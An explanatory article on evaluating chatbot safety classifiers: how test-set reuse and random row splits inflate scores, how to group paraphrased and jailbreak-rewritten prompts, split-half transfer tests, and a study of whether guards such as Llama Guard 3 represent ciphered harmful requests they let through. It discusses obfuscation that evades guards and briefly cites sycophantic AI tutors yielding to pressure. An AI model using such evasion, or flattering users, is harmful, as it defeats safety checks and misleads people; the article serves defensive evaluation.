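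The choice also depends on which measure the evaluator uses. Weng and colleagues picked one instruction per model by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. For two of the seven models, this selected an instruction that made many mistakes, because those mistakes were less confident. Its AUROC on the training data was below 0.5, so it tended to rank safe inputs above unsafe ones.

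They then used UnsafeBench's training samples again to choose the best combination of instruction and score correction for each model, and compared it with a corrected average of all 15 instructions. The chosen instruction had a lower log loss than the average for all seven models on UnsafeBench's test samples, which are new images from the same source. On HoliSafe-Bench, a different benchmark, the average did better for six of the seven.

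Software can also search for an instruction. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites an instruction and keeps versions that score better on labelled examples. Their judges read the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it, and had to flag notes with errors, such as a missing allergy. The judges flag or pass each text as a safety classifier does, although this is not safety classification in the usual sense.

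Fox and colleagues kept the data for tuning separate from the data for reporting. They removed the 22 consultations used in an early exploratory search from the evaluation of every judge. In the main search, GEPA learned from 65 other consultations and used them to select instructions. Before that search, the researchers set aside 151 pairs of notes from another 47 consultations. Each pair contained a note with an error and the same note without it.

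Rewording the instruction, combining several votes and using GEPA all changed how readily the judges flagged notes but, with one exception, did not make them usefully better at telling notes with omissions from complete ones. The exception was an instruction produced by GEPA that changed the procedure, telling the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one. With it, the judge flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. When Fox and colleagues moved on to notes written by commercial AI products, none of the thresholds from their benchmark carried over, and they had to set new ones.

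### Why reuse did little harm on large test sets

Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, and studies have found less overfitting than the theory might suggest. On the competition site Kaggle, teams can submit predictions many times and see their scores on one part of the test data, while a hidden part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared scores on the two parts across more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

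Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points, but the models that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of reusing the original test set.

ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, and Fomin lists 400 for HarmBench and 520 for AdvBench, two other common sets. The calculation for 20 equally good configurations, each with a true rate of 80%, gives very different results at these sizes.

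| Test items | Standard error, in points | Average excess, independent errors | Average excess, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The calculation predicts an excess of only a few tenths of a point on ImageNet, which would be hard to notice. The findings about large test sets are consistent with this, and they give little reason to expect a small excess on small test sets. The excess also depends on the true rate. If a guard catches 98% or 99% of plain harmful requests, its score can rise by at most two points. The false-positive rate, which was 23% for Llama Guard 3 on JailbreakBench, and the detection rate for rewritten requests have more room to improve.

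Splitting a small test set also makes the reported score less precise. If the evaluator chooses among the 20 configurations on 50 requests and reports the score on the other 50, that score has a standard error of 5.7 points. Using all 100 requests for both steps gives a typical error of about 5.0 points when the configurations' scores have a correlation of 0.8, even with the upward bias included, so the reused score is on average slightly closer to the true rate. However, its confidence interval does not correct for the bias, and a nominal 95% interval around the highest score would contain the true rate of 80% only about four times in five.

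## What counts as one item when prompts are split

For a split test set to remove the advantage gained by tuning, the report half must contain requests that are missing from the tuning half. Shuffling all the prompts and cutting the list in two does not achieve this, because most requests end up in both halves in different forms.

### Why a random split by row fails

The test set described earlier has 200 requests in five forms each, stored as 1,000 rows. Suppose an evaluator moves 500 random rows to the tuning half. For each row left in the report half, the other four forms of the same request each had about an even chance of being moved. The probability that all four stayed in the report half is about (1/2)⁴, or 6%, so about 94% of report rows have at least one other form of the same request in the tuning half.

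If each request has m forms and a random share q of the rows is in the report set, the proportion of report rows with another form of the same request in the fitting set is 1 − q^(m−1). With five forms per request, this is 99.8% in five-fold cross-validation, where the evaluator cuts the rows into five parts (folds) and scores each part after fitting on the other four. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, defines the leakage rate as the share of test images with a near copy in the training set. The rate is 75% when the images are split at random and zero when near copies are kept together.

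Each leaked row can raise the score simply because the classifier recognises the request.

### How much copies added in hate-speech detection

Hate speech researchers ran into this problem before safety classifiers for chatbots existed. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) reran two published detectors of racist and sexist tweets with F1 scores above 90%. The developers of one detector had tripled the hateful tweets to balance the classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. When Arango and colleagues split first and copied only training tweets, the average F1 over the three classes fell from 94.5% to 79.6%. The other detector's developers had learned numerical representations of words from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. Learning them from the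 training tweets alone lowered F1 from 93.1% to 73.1%.

To show how much copies can help a detector, Arango and colleagues imagine one that calls a test tweet hateful only if the same tweet is in the training set. They calculate that, with 85% of the data used for training, 38% of the tripled tweets have copies in both the training and test sets, and they take 38% as this detector's recall. That is far too low, because nearly all the other tripled tweets are entirely in the training set and so don't count toward recall. A hateful tweet in the test set lacks a training copy only if both its other copies are also in the test set, which has a probability of 0.15², or about 2%. The detector's recall would therefore be about 98%.

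Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in this dataset, so a detector could also do well by recognising their style. When Arango and colleagues kept each user's tweets on the same side of the split, F1 fell to 43.9% and 34.9% for the two detectors. Those scores are for two classes instead of three, and the new test set was also unusual. One user had written over 90% of the racist tweets, and at least 85% of each class had to be in the training set, so the racist tweets in the test set all came from the few other people who had written any. When Arango and colleagues limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset, the detectors reached 78.4% and 75.8% on users they had not seen.

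Test designers have since added purpose-written cases. *HateCheck* (2020) contrasts hateful texts with similar harmless ones, and showed that detectors overreact to particular words. Researchers also now use software to rewrite requests and collect responses, which produces far more copies. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, trained classifiers to judge whether a chatbot's response is harmful. They put 9,968 source prompts to 16 models, using several attack techniques, and got 563,216 rows, or about 57 per prompt. They kept all rows with the same question text in the same fold, because a question that draws a harmful answer from one model may well draw one from another.

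Other developers check only for identical text. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a random split and verifies that no text occurs in two parts by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each text. Changing one character changes the hash, so this check misses a copy with an extra comma. *NeuroArmor* (2026) also reports no identical rows across its split, but states that this does not prove that the parts have no requests in common.

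### Building the groups

An evaluator can record where each prompt came from, link near copies, merge the links into groups, and assign each whole group to one side of the split. For example, suppose a classifier has to sort six harmless prompts into questions about plants and questions about cooking. The prompts come from two collections, A and B, which number their source requests separately.

| Prompt | Text | Source | Label |
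|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How often should I water a cactus in winter? | A1 | Plants |
| 2 | How often should I water a cactus in winter, please? | B1 | Plants |
| 3 | You are a gardener, and a visitor asks you how often to water a cactus in winter. | B1 | Plants |
| 4 | How much water does a cactus need in the cold months? | A2 | Plants |
| 5 | How long should I boil an egg? | A3 | Cooking |
| 6 | How do I stop rice from sticking? | A4 | Cooking |

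The source record links prompts 2 and 3 because prompt 3 is a role-play version of prompt 2. The evaluator should also record the template used for each rewrite, such as the gardener framing.

To find near copies, the evaluator converts each text to lower case, removes punctuation, and lists every run of five consecutive characters, called a shingle. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either. Prompt 1 has 39 shingles, and all of them occur in prompt 2, which has 46, so their similarity is 39/46, or 0.85. With a cut-off of 0.8, the two are near copies. Prompts 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.31, and no other pair is close to 0.8.

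Comparing every pair takes too long for large collections, since 25,000 prompts make 312 million pairs. MinHash shortens each comparison by using a function to give every shingle a random-looking number and keeping only the smallest number for each text. The smallest number across two texts is equally likely to belong to any of their shingles, and the texts' minima match exactly when that shingle appears in both. So the chance of a match is the Jaccard similarity. With 128 such functions, prompts 1 and 2 would match on about 109.

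Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids most of the comparisons. It splits each text's 128 numbers into, say, 16 bands of eight, and compares two texts only if they match on a whole band. For texts with similarity J, the probability of a match is 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶, which is 99% for prompts 1 and 2 and 0.1% for prompts 1 and 3. At a similarity of 0.73 it is 75%, so the evaluator should compute the exact similarity of each matching pair. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, did this with a cut-off of 0.8 when they tested a filter against prompt injections. Their 25,000 prompts formed 21,807 groups, so about 13% of the prompts were additional to the first in their group.

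Union-find groups the linked prompts. Each prompt starts as the representative of its own group. For each link, the program looks up the representatives of the two prompts and merges their groups if the representatives differ. For example, if a near-copy link joins prompts 1 and 2 and a shared source record joins prompts 2 and 3, all three end up in the same group, even though no direct link connects 1 and 3.

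The last step assigns the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5} and {6} to two folds. Jeon and colleagues used StratifiedGroupKFold, a function in the Python library scikit-learn. It starts with the groups that have the most uneven label counts and puts each in the fold that keeps the labels best balanced. Here, one fold gets prompts 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the other gets 4 and 6. Each fold has one cooking question, but the plant questions divide three to one because a group cannot be split.

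This split still leaks, because prompt 4 paraphrases prompt 1. Linking the two merges all four plant prompts into a single item, so no split can put plant prompts on both sides. The six prompts contain only one distinct question about plants, which is too few for a held-out test.

### Gate AI's estimate of leakage

Comparing a split by row with a grouped split should show how much leakage adds to a score. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, made this comparison for Gate, a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. They ran five-fold cross-validation twice with the same model and settings, once assigning rows to folds at random while balancing the labels, and once keeping groups together. Two rows were in the same group if they were pieces of the same long prompt, or if MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing linked them at a Jaccard similarity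 of about 0.8. They estimated leakage by subtracting the F1 of the grouped split from the F1 of the split by row.

Goehausen and Sousa report an F1 of 98.7% for the split by row at the detector's default threshold, but they do not report the difference between the row and grouped splits. They call this difference uninformative when the data contain neither prompts cut into pieces nor near copies. Every group then has one member, so the grouped split is another random split by row, and the difference is close to zero however many paraphrased requests appear on both sides of the split. No prompt in their data was long enough to be cut up, so any groups had to come from text matching alone.

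An earlier version of the comparison kept groups together but didn't balance the labels across folds. Some folds had more attacks than others, which also changed F1, so the difference in F1 reflected both the imbalance and leakage.

As a control, they also shuffled the true labels and compared Gate's existing predictions with them. The AUROC was 0.51, which they take as a sign that nothing leaked. But the predictions were already fixed, so the AUROC would be close to 0.5 whether or not anything had leaked. A stronger control would give each request one random label, shared by all its forms, and refit the classifier on those labels. On a split by row, the classifier could then score well above 0.5 only by recognising requests it had seen in training.

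### Copies that text matching misses, and partners it should keep

Comparing shingles catches small edits but little else. Prompts 1 and 4 ask the same question but have a similarity of 0.12, barely above the 0.10 between prompt 1 and the question about boiling an egg, which match slightly because both contain "should I". An encoded copy may share no shingles with its source. Goehausen and Sousa say their groups do not cover heavy paraphrasing, changes of language or encoding, and they plan to add comparisons of meaning.

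These are common kinds of jailbreak rewrites, so the source record matters more than any matching software. Keeping that record takes almost no effort when evaluators make the rewrites themselves. For prompts collected elsewhere, they can decode the text before matching, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) compared AdvBench with other collections of attacks. Few AdvBench prompts shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with the others, but about 15% had a close match by embedding.

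Looser matching also links requests that should stay separate. "How often should I water a cactus in summer?" has a similarity of 0.73 with prompt 1, although it needs a different answer. Adding "the" before "winter" in prompt 1 doesn't change the question, but the two versions have a similarity of only 0.78. No cut-off reliably separates these two kinds of case.

The benign prompts in JailbreakBench are particularly likely to be matched with their harmful partners, because each pair shares a topic. If a program deletes all but one prompt from every set of matches, it may discard the benign requests needed to test whether a guard overreacts to sensitive topics. Grouping does less damage, since it only puts both partners on the same side of the split. Goehausen and Sousa search for near-identical prompts with conflicting labels and send them to people for relabelling. This makes sense for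 merged public datasets, but in a set built from matched pairs, the conflicting labels may be deliberate.

Long templates cause the worst merging. Two unrelated 40-character requests that follow the same 400-character role-play text have a similarity of about 0.83. If all 200 requests in the example use such a template, the matching links all 200 role-play prompts. The source records then link each role-play prompt to the other forms of its request, so the whole test set becomes one group. The evaluator can avoid this by matching only the plain requests and putting every rewrite in the same group as its source.

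Union-find can also link texts into long chains in which each text resembles the next but the first and last have little in common. E-Waste-Bench instead compares each image with the central image of a group. Every member of a group therefore closely resembles its central image, though two similar images may end up in different groups.

For a probe, the evaluator should also check for duplicate activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports probes that reached an AUROC close to 1.0 in a control where there should have been nothing to detect. Averaging activations over short or formulaic responses had produced identical or nearly identical vectors, and the random split had put them in both the training and test sets. Keeping each cluster of duplicates in one fold prevented this leakage.

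### New requests and new rewrites

Grouping prompts by request ensures that the report half contains new requests, but their rewrites may still be of familiar types. An evaluator who also holds back some types of rewrite can measure the classifier's performance on each of the four combinations of familiar or new requests with familiar or new types of rewrite.

| | Rewrite type used in tuning | New rewrite type |
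|---|---|---|
| **Request used in tuning** | Does the classifier handle the prompts it was tuned on? | Does it recognise a known request in an unfamiliar form? |
| **New request** | Does it handle new requests in familiar forms? | Does it handle new requests in unfamiliar forms? |

In the example, the evaluator could tune on 100 requests in three forms, counting the plain text as one. That uses 300 prompts and leaves 200 with known requests in new forms, 300 with new requests in known forms, and 200 in which both are new. Half the prompts in each group are harmful. The last group is closest to an unanticipated attack, but it contains only 50 distinct harmful requests and two new types of rewrite, so it provides little evidence about rewrites in general.

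A probe fitted on plain requests and scored on rewrites of those requests belongs in the top right of the table. A high score there matters to a company that only has to block a fixed list of requests. Reusing requests also makes sense when measuring how much rewriting weakens a finished system. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a test that gives a system plain requests and then altered versions of them, so the change in score is not due to a change of topic.

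*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tested a jailbreak detector on attacks whose goals were absent from its calibration data, and in most cases the scores differed little from those for familiar goals. New types of rewrite can be harder to detect than new goals. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) left one type of jailbreak at a time out of training and found that the classifier was less likely to detect a type the more distinctive it was. Detection was nearly perfect for three types from the same family, because the other members of the family stayed in the training data. Related types of rewrite therefore need to be grouped when prompts are split, as much as related requests do.

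Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, split their data by request in a test of AI tutors. In each dialogue, a student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student presses the tutor to agree. The basic unit is a trap family, which consists of one misconception, its correction, and the arguments a student might use. Each of the 360 families appears in nine versions, which combine three levels of student confidence with three kinds of pressure: misplaced jargon, an appeal to authority such as class notes, and a plea not to be told one is wrong. They used 108 families to calibrate the test and refine the scoring rules, and the other 252 for their results. If they had split the 3,240 dialogues by row in the same proportion, 94% of the dialogues used for results would have had another version of the same misconception in the calibration set.

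Both sides of the split contain the same three kinds of pressure, with wording from the same lists. The split therefore tests whether the scoring rules work for new misconceptions under familiar pressure (the bottom left of the table). It doesn't test whether they work under a fourth kind of pressure.

Families also affect the error bars. Kasneci and Kasneci report that one tutor gave in to misplaced jargon in 17.9% of dialogues, plus or minus 2.7 points. That margin is right for 756 unrelated dialogues, but these covered 252 misconceptions, each at three levels of confidence, and the failures were concentrated in a few families. If results within a family had a correlation of 0.6, the margin would be 4.0 points. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş repeated all their comparisons with near copies grouped together. Most of their conclusions held, but the p-value for the effect of removing one component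 rose from 0.018 to 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

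## How a split-half transfer test works

If an evaluator fits a probe on plain requests and scores it on encoded versions of the same requests, only the encoding is held out, so the probe can score well just by recognising the requests. Zhang and colleagues found this error in their own first design. A split-half transfer test avoids it by fitting the probe on half of the requests and scoring it on encoded versions of the other half. It also measures how much recognition added to the original score.

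A probe can easily recognize the requests it was fitted on because it has so many weights. Each list of activations in Llama Guard 3 has 4,096 numbers, so a probe fitted on 200 requests has about 20 times as many weights as examples. It could almost certainly separate the 200 requests perfectly even if their labels were random. If encoding a request changes its activations only a little, the probe will give the encoded version the label it learned for the plain one.

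*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a paper on texts that language models have memorised, describes an extreme case. A probe fitted to tell one memorised text from one control text was 100% accurate on every model tested, but it had learned the words of the two texts and nothing about memorisation. The researchers therefore fitted the probe on all texts but one and tested it on versions of the text left out.

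### The procedure

Suppose an evaluator has JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 benign requests and wants to know whether a probe fitted on plain text (the source form) also works on one encoding (the target form). Each set of near-duplicate requests already counts as one item.

1. Shuffle the harmful items and the benign items separately, and put 50 of each in the fitting half. The rest form the new half.
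2. Fit the probe on the fitting half in plain text, and make every other choice, such as the layer, on that half too.
3. Score the new half in encoded form. Call this AUROC A_new.
4. Score the fitting half in encoded form. Call this AUROC A_seen.
5. Score the new half in plain text, which shows how well the probe handles new requests without any encoding.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with new random halves, for example 200 times as Zhang and colleagues did, and average each score.
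7. Recompute every baseline over the same kind of splits.

For comparison, the evaluator also needs A_full, the AUROC of a probe fitted on all 200 plain requests and scored on their encoded versions.

Step 2 matters because a layer chosen on all 200 requests was chosen partly for how well it works on the new half. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) treat tuning as part of the method under test and consider it valid as long as it uses only the training side of each split.

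Shuffling the two classes separately keeps each half balanced, but it breaks up JailbreakBench's matched pairs. About half of the harmful requests in the new half then have their benign partner in the fitting half. A probe fitted on the benign partner may learn to treat its topic as benign and score the harmful request too low, which would reduce A_new for a reason unrelated to the encoding. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping both members of each pair in the same half, which also keeps the classes balanced.

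The same procedure works for a classifier with no weights to fit, such as an instructed judge. The evaluator chooses the best instruction on one half and scores it on the other. To test a threshold, they have to compare detection and false-positive rates, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Separating memory from sample size

A_new is usually lower than A_full, but this drop can have two causes. The probe has not seen the requests it is scoring, and it has also learned from 100 requests instead of 200. A_seen separates the two:

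A_full − A_new = (A_full − A_seen) + (A_seen − A_new)

The first difference is the training-size effect. Both scores come from testing a probe on requests it was fitted on, but one probe was fitted on twice as many. The second difference is item memory, since the same probe produces both scores and only the requests differ. The table shows both differences for two invented probes.

| | A_full | A_seen | A_new | Total drop | Training-size effect | Item memory |
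|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Probe 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Probe 1 scored high largely because it recognised requests it was fitted on. Its training-size effect is slightly negative because a probe with fewer requests to fit can fit each one more closely. Zhang and colleagues applied this check to the number of prompts that a guard seemed to understand but didn't block, and found a negative effect in five of six cases. Probe 2 memorised little, and most of its drop came from the smaller fitting set.

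To find out how much better the probe would handle new requests with more data, the evaluator can change the split, for example by fitting on 80% of the items and scoring on 20%. If A_new for Probe 1 rises from 0.82 to 0.86, more requests would probably help. The training-size effect does not show this, because A_full and A_seen both come from familiar requests.

### A ceiling and baselines

A score of 0.82 on new encoded requests could mean that the encoding hides some of the harm, or that the probe scores no higher on new plain requests. Step 5 distinguishes these cases by measuring the probe's score on new plain requests, which serves as a within-form ceiling. If Probe 1 reaches 0.93 there, the encoding lowers its score by 0.11. Its A_full of 0.96 should then have looked suspicious, because a probe would rarely score higher on encoded text than on plain text, the form it was fitted on.

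Zhang and colleagues computed their ceiling by five-fold cross-validation, which fits each probe on 80% of the items, while their transfer test used 50%. Part of the gap between the ceiling and the transfer score may therefore come from the difference in training set size. Computing the ceiling on the same halves avoids this problem and needs no extra fitting.

Baselines show what a probe can score without detecting harm. One baseline is the AUROC from ranking prompts by length. Another is the probe's AUROC on encodings that the underlying language model cannot decode, which presumably give the probe no content to detect. Zhang and colleagues set their minimum at the average AUROC on such encodings plus two standard deviations. They recomputed it with split items because recognition of unsplit items could raise the minimum, making it too strict for a held-out score.

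### Why the spread over splits is not a confidence interval

Suppose Probe 1's A_new averages 0.82 over 200 splits, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between splits. About 95% of the splits then fall between 0.74 and 0.90. Zhang and colleagues report such a range and warn that it is not a confidence interval. Dividing 0.04 by the square root of 200 would give a much narrower interval, from 0.814 to 0.826, but that calculation is valid only for 200 independent test sets, and every split here uses the same 200 requests. If those requests are unusually easy, the average will be too high no matter how many times the evaluator splits them.

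Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, give the variance of an average over K random splits:

Var(average) = σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

σ² is the variance of the result from a single split if the evaluator drew new requests each time, and τ is the covariance between the results of two splits of the same requests. More splits shrink the first term towards zero but leave τ. The squared standard deviation between splits estimates σ² − τ, so it cannot by itself reveal how large τ is.

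Nadeau and Bengio therefore approximate τ by assuming that a classifier's result on an item does not depend on which other items it was fitted on. This gives a corrected standard error:

standard error = (standard deviation between splits) × √(1/K + n_test/n_train)

With two equal halves, n_test/n_train is 1, and Probe 1's standard error is 0.040. The corrected 95% interval is 0.74 to 0.90, which matches the range of the splits only because the halves are equal. If the evaluator fits on 80% of the items and scores the other 20%, the standard error is about half the standard deviation between splits. If they fit on 20% and score 80%, it is about twice that standard deviation.

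In simulations, Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 sets of 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset. A test that treated the splits as independent rejected true null hypotheses far more often than the intended 10%, while the corrected test stayed close to 10%. They call the approximation behind their correction naive, and it can err in either direction. It is especially doubtful for a probe whose scores depend heavily on the requests it was fitted on. They derived it for average errors, so it is only a rough guide for AUROC.

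Eve and colleagues found that repeated splitting can help more than this approximation predicts. With 20% of the data used for testing, the approximation implies that averaging can reduce the noise from having few test items no more than a test set five times as large would. In their experiments on real data, the benefit depended on the learning algorithm. At best, 20 splits reduced this noise as much as a test set about 11 times as large would have. Their measure leaves out differences in quality between the fitted models, and τ still sets a limit. They recommend splitting repeatedly, which takes little compute for a linear probe.

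### An interval for new items

An evaluator first has to decide whether the confidence interval is for one finished classifier or for the method that produced it. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (*Cross-validation*, 2021) prove that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted on other training sets from the same population, not the error of the model at hand. They also show that standard confidence intervals from cross-validation can contain the true error much less often than intended, because cross-validation uses each data point for both fitting and testing.

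For one finished classifier, the evaluator can fit once on one half and estimate the uncertainty on the other half by bootstrapping. The evaluator repeatedly samples items from that half at random with replacement, keeping all forms of an item together, then computes the AUROC for each sample and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This interval reflects variation from the choice of test items but not from refitting the classifier, so it suits a company that wants to know how well its existing classifier will work.

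A confidence interval for the method must also account for the choice of fitting items. The evaluator can draw 100 harmful and 100 benign items with replacement from the full set, run the whole split-half test on that draw, and repeat this several hundred times. The standard deviation of the resulting averages estimates the standard error. Repeated copies of an item within a draw must stay in the same half, or the same item could be used for both fitting and scoring. Each draw contains only about 63 distinct items per 100, which tends to lower the scores, so the evaluator should centre the interval on the original average.

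With 500 draws and 200 splits each, this takes 100,000 fits. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster version that also works for AUROC. This version uses a random effects model to separate the variation between draws from the variation between splits, so the evaluator doesn't need hundreds of splits per draw to average out the variation between splits.

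### Reading the results

The scores narrow down the possible explanations but rarely leave only one.

| Result | Explanations that remain open | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|
| A_seen and A_new both high | The classifier detects harm in the target form; it uses a trait such as length that differs between harmful and benign prompts in both halves; or paraphrases of the same request are in both halves | Compare with the length baseline and search for missed paraphrases |
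| A_seen high, A_new low | The classifier recognises requests; or the fitting half is too small to teach it a general rule | Fit on a larger share of the items |
| A_seen and A_new both low | The target form hides the content; or the content is present but the classifier cannot use it in that form; or the classifier fails on plain requests too | Look at the within-form ceiling |
| Results differ widely between splits, or when the two halves swap roles | There are too few items; or a few unusual items or missed near copies decide the result | Find the items that the high-scoring splits have in common |

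In the third case, the guard may still encode the prompts' content. A linear probe tests only one layer and one position, and the content may be elsewhere or in a form that no linear probe can detect. Zhang and colleagues label such cases "unmeasured".

### Split-half reliability is a different test

Psychologists have long used a test with a similar name. To measure split-half reliability, they divide a questionnaire's questions into two halves, score every person on both, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. Each half is shorter than the full questionnaire and therefore less reliable, so they adjust the correlation r with the Spearman-Brown formula:

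reliability of the full test = 2r/(1 + r)

An evaluator could do the same with 20 guards by comparing their detection rates on two halves of a benchmark. A correlation of 0.6 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.75 for the whole benchmark. This measures how consistently the benchmark ranks these guards, not whether they detect harm in new requests. If some of the developers had trained on the entire benchmark, their guards would do well on both halves and reliability could be very high. If all 20 guards were equally good, the differences between them would be due to chance and reliability would be close to zero, even if each guard caught 95% of new harmful requests.

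A probe can also have consistent weights without transferring. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a probe direction that hardly changed across resampled parts of the training data, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999 (1 means identical directions). The paper notes that this stability does not establish that the probe works in other domains.

### What a clean split can still miss

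Even if the two halves share no requests, harmful and benign examples may differ in the same irrelevant way in both halves. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026), Kadadekar tested this on BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets in which people labelled chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Kadadekar split the prompts into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets, and kept all responses to a prompt in the same set.

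Kadadekar then gave the classifier only the prompts, without the responses it was supposed to judge. Four language models each converted the prompts into embeddings. The classifier scored each prompt by whether its embedding was closer to the average embedding for safe responses or the average for unsafe ones. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on the language model. The classifier had learned which kinds of prompts tend to get unsafe responses, and what it learned also applied to new prompts.

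To remove this clue, Kadadekar kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response. When the classifier read only the prompts, its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on BeaverTails. On PKU-SafeRLHF it was exactly 0.50, because each remaining pair had one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt, so both got the same score. When the classifier read the responses instead, its AUROC was 0.59 to 0.62 on the matched BeaverTails set and 0.67 to 0.74 on the matched PKU-SafeRLHF set. It could therefore learn something from the responses, but less than it had seemed to learn from the prompts alone on the full datasets.

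A classifier that judges responses can be misled by the prompt, so it needs a prompt-only check as well as an item split. A request's length, topic or source can likewise mislead a classifier that judges requests. JailbreakBench matches its harmful and benign requests by topic, but the harmful ones are longer on average in any random half, so splitting doesn't remove the advantage of ranking by length.

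An item split also draws both halves from the same collection of prompts. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used about 60% of the prompts in their benchmarks to compute a patch that strengthens a model's refusals, then tested it on the rest. They point out that this measures generalisation within those benchmarks, not transfer to a different distribution of prompts. When they recomputed the patch with only the benign prompts replaced by ones from another collection, its effects on unnecessary refusals and general ability could switch between gains and losses on some of the models it had harmed.

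## What an item-level holdout removed in a study of obfuscated prompts

When a guard lets an obfuscated harmful request through, its activations may still carry the request's content. Zhang and colleagues used a probe to measure how often this happens. Their first figures were far too high because they had trained the probe on the same requests it later scored. For one transformation, splitting the requests between training and scoring cut their main count from 17 to 8 per 100 for Llama Guard 3 and from 23 to 7 for WildGuard.

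### Two reasons a guard passes a request

A guard may pass an obfuscated request because it never recovered the meaning, or because it recovered the meaning and still output "safe". Both lower the detection rate in the same way, but they need different fixes. More training on safety verdicts can teach a guard to act on content it already represents, but it can't help if the activations contain nothing about the harm.

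Earlier work gave some reason to expect that a guard's activations contain information its output doesn't reflect. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a harm detector from neurons in several layers of a language model and report that it outperformed guards that use only the last layer. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that risks in an AI agent's sequences of tool calls can be readable from activations even when a guard's output misses them. Zhang and colleagues consider the harm detector the closest earlier work to their own, but Jiao and colleagues built a new guard instead of examining existing ones, and they tested no encoded requests.

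Zhang and colleagues applied each of 19 reversible transformations to JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and 100 matched benign ones. Twelve were ciphers and character codes, two changed the order of the text, and five were surface changes to the characters. A fixed line before each transformed request named the transformation.

The researchers fitted a linear probe on the plain requests and applied it, without refitting, to the guard's activations on the transformed ones. A probe refitted on transformed text could have separated harmful from benign requests using any difference between the two sets, even if the guard had not recovered their meaning. A request counted as represented if its probe score was above the 75th percentile of benign scores under the same transformation. The guard's verdict came from the same pass, so each harmful request fell into one of four groups, according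 to whether it was represented and whether the guard flagged it.

| | Guard blocks the request | Guard passes the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe finds harmful content** | Blocked on content | Represented but not blocked |
| **Probe finds none** | Blocked without being represented | Never represented |

If the probe was not reliable for a transformation, the study recorded the result as "unmeasured". Counting those requests as never represented would have attributed the probe's failure to the guard.

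### The screens

Zhang and colleagues applied four successive screens to decide which transformations the probe was reliable for. In the table, "undecodable" means that the guard's base model, the general language model that its developer turned into the guard, could not restore any of the requests when told to write out the original text.

| Screen | Transformations left, Llama Guard 3 | Transformations left, WildGuard | Undecodable among them, Llama Guard 3 | Undecodable among them, WildGuard |
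|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free permutation test | 17 | 12 | at least 10 | at least 7 |
| Length-matched permutation test | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Control floor | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Item-level holdout | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The free permutation test keeps the probe's scores and shuffles the harmful and benign labels 200 times. After each shuffle, it records the highest AUROC among the 64 places where the probe can read activations. A transformation passes if its highest AUROC with the true labels would be rare among these values (p below 0.05). Using the highest value from each shuffle corrects for picking the best place. Most passes were still false positives, because the base models could decode only 7 and 5 of the 19 transformations.

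The length-matched test shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length. Harmful requests in JailbreakBench are longer on average, and the transformations preserve that difference, so a probe that detects only length can score higher on the real labels than on freely shuffled ones.

The control floor is a minimum AUROC, set at the average for the undecodable transformations plus two standard deviations. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it removes the remaining undecodable transformations almost by construction, since they define the floor. It also removed one transformation that Llama Guard 3's base model could partly decode.

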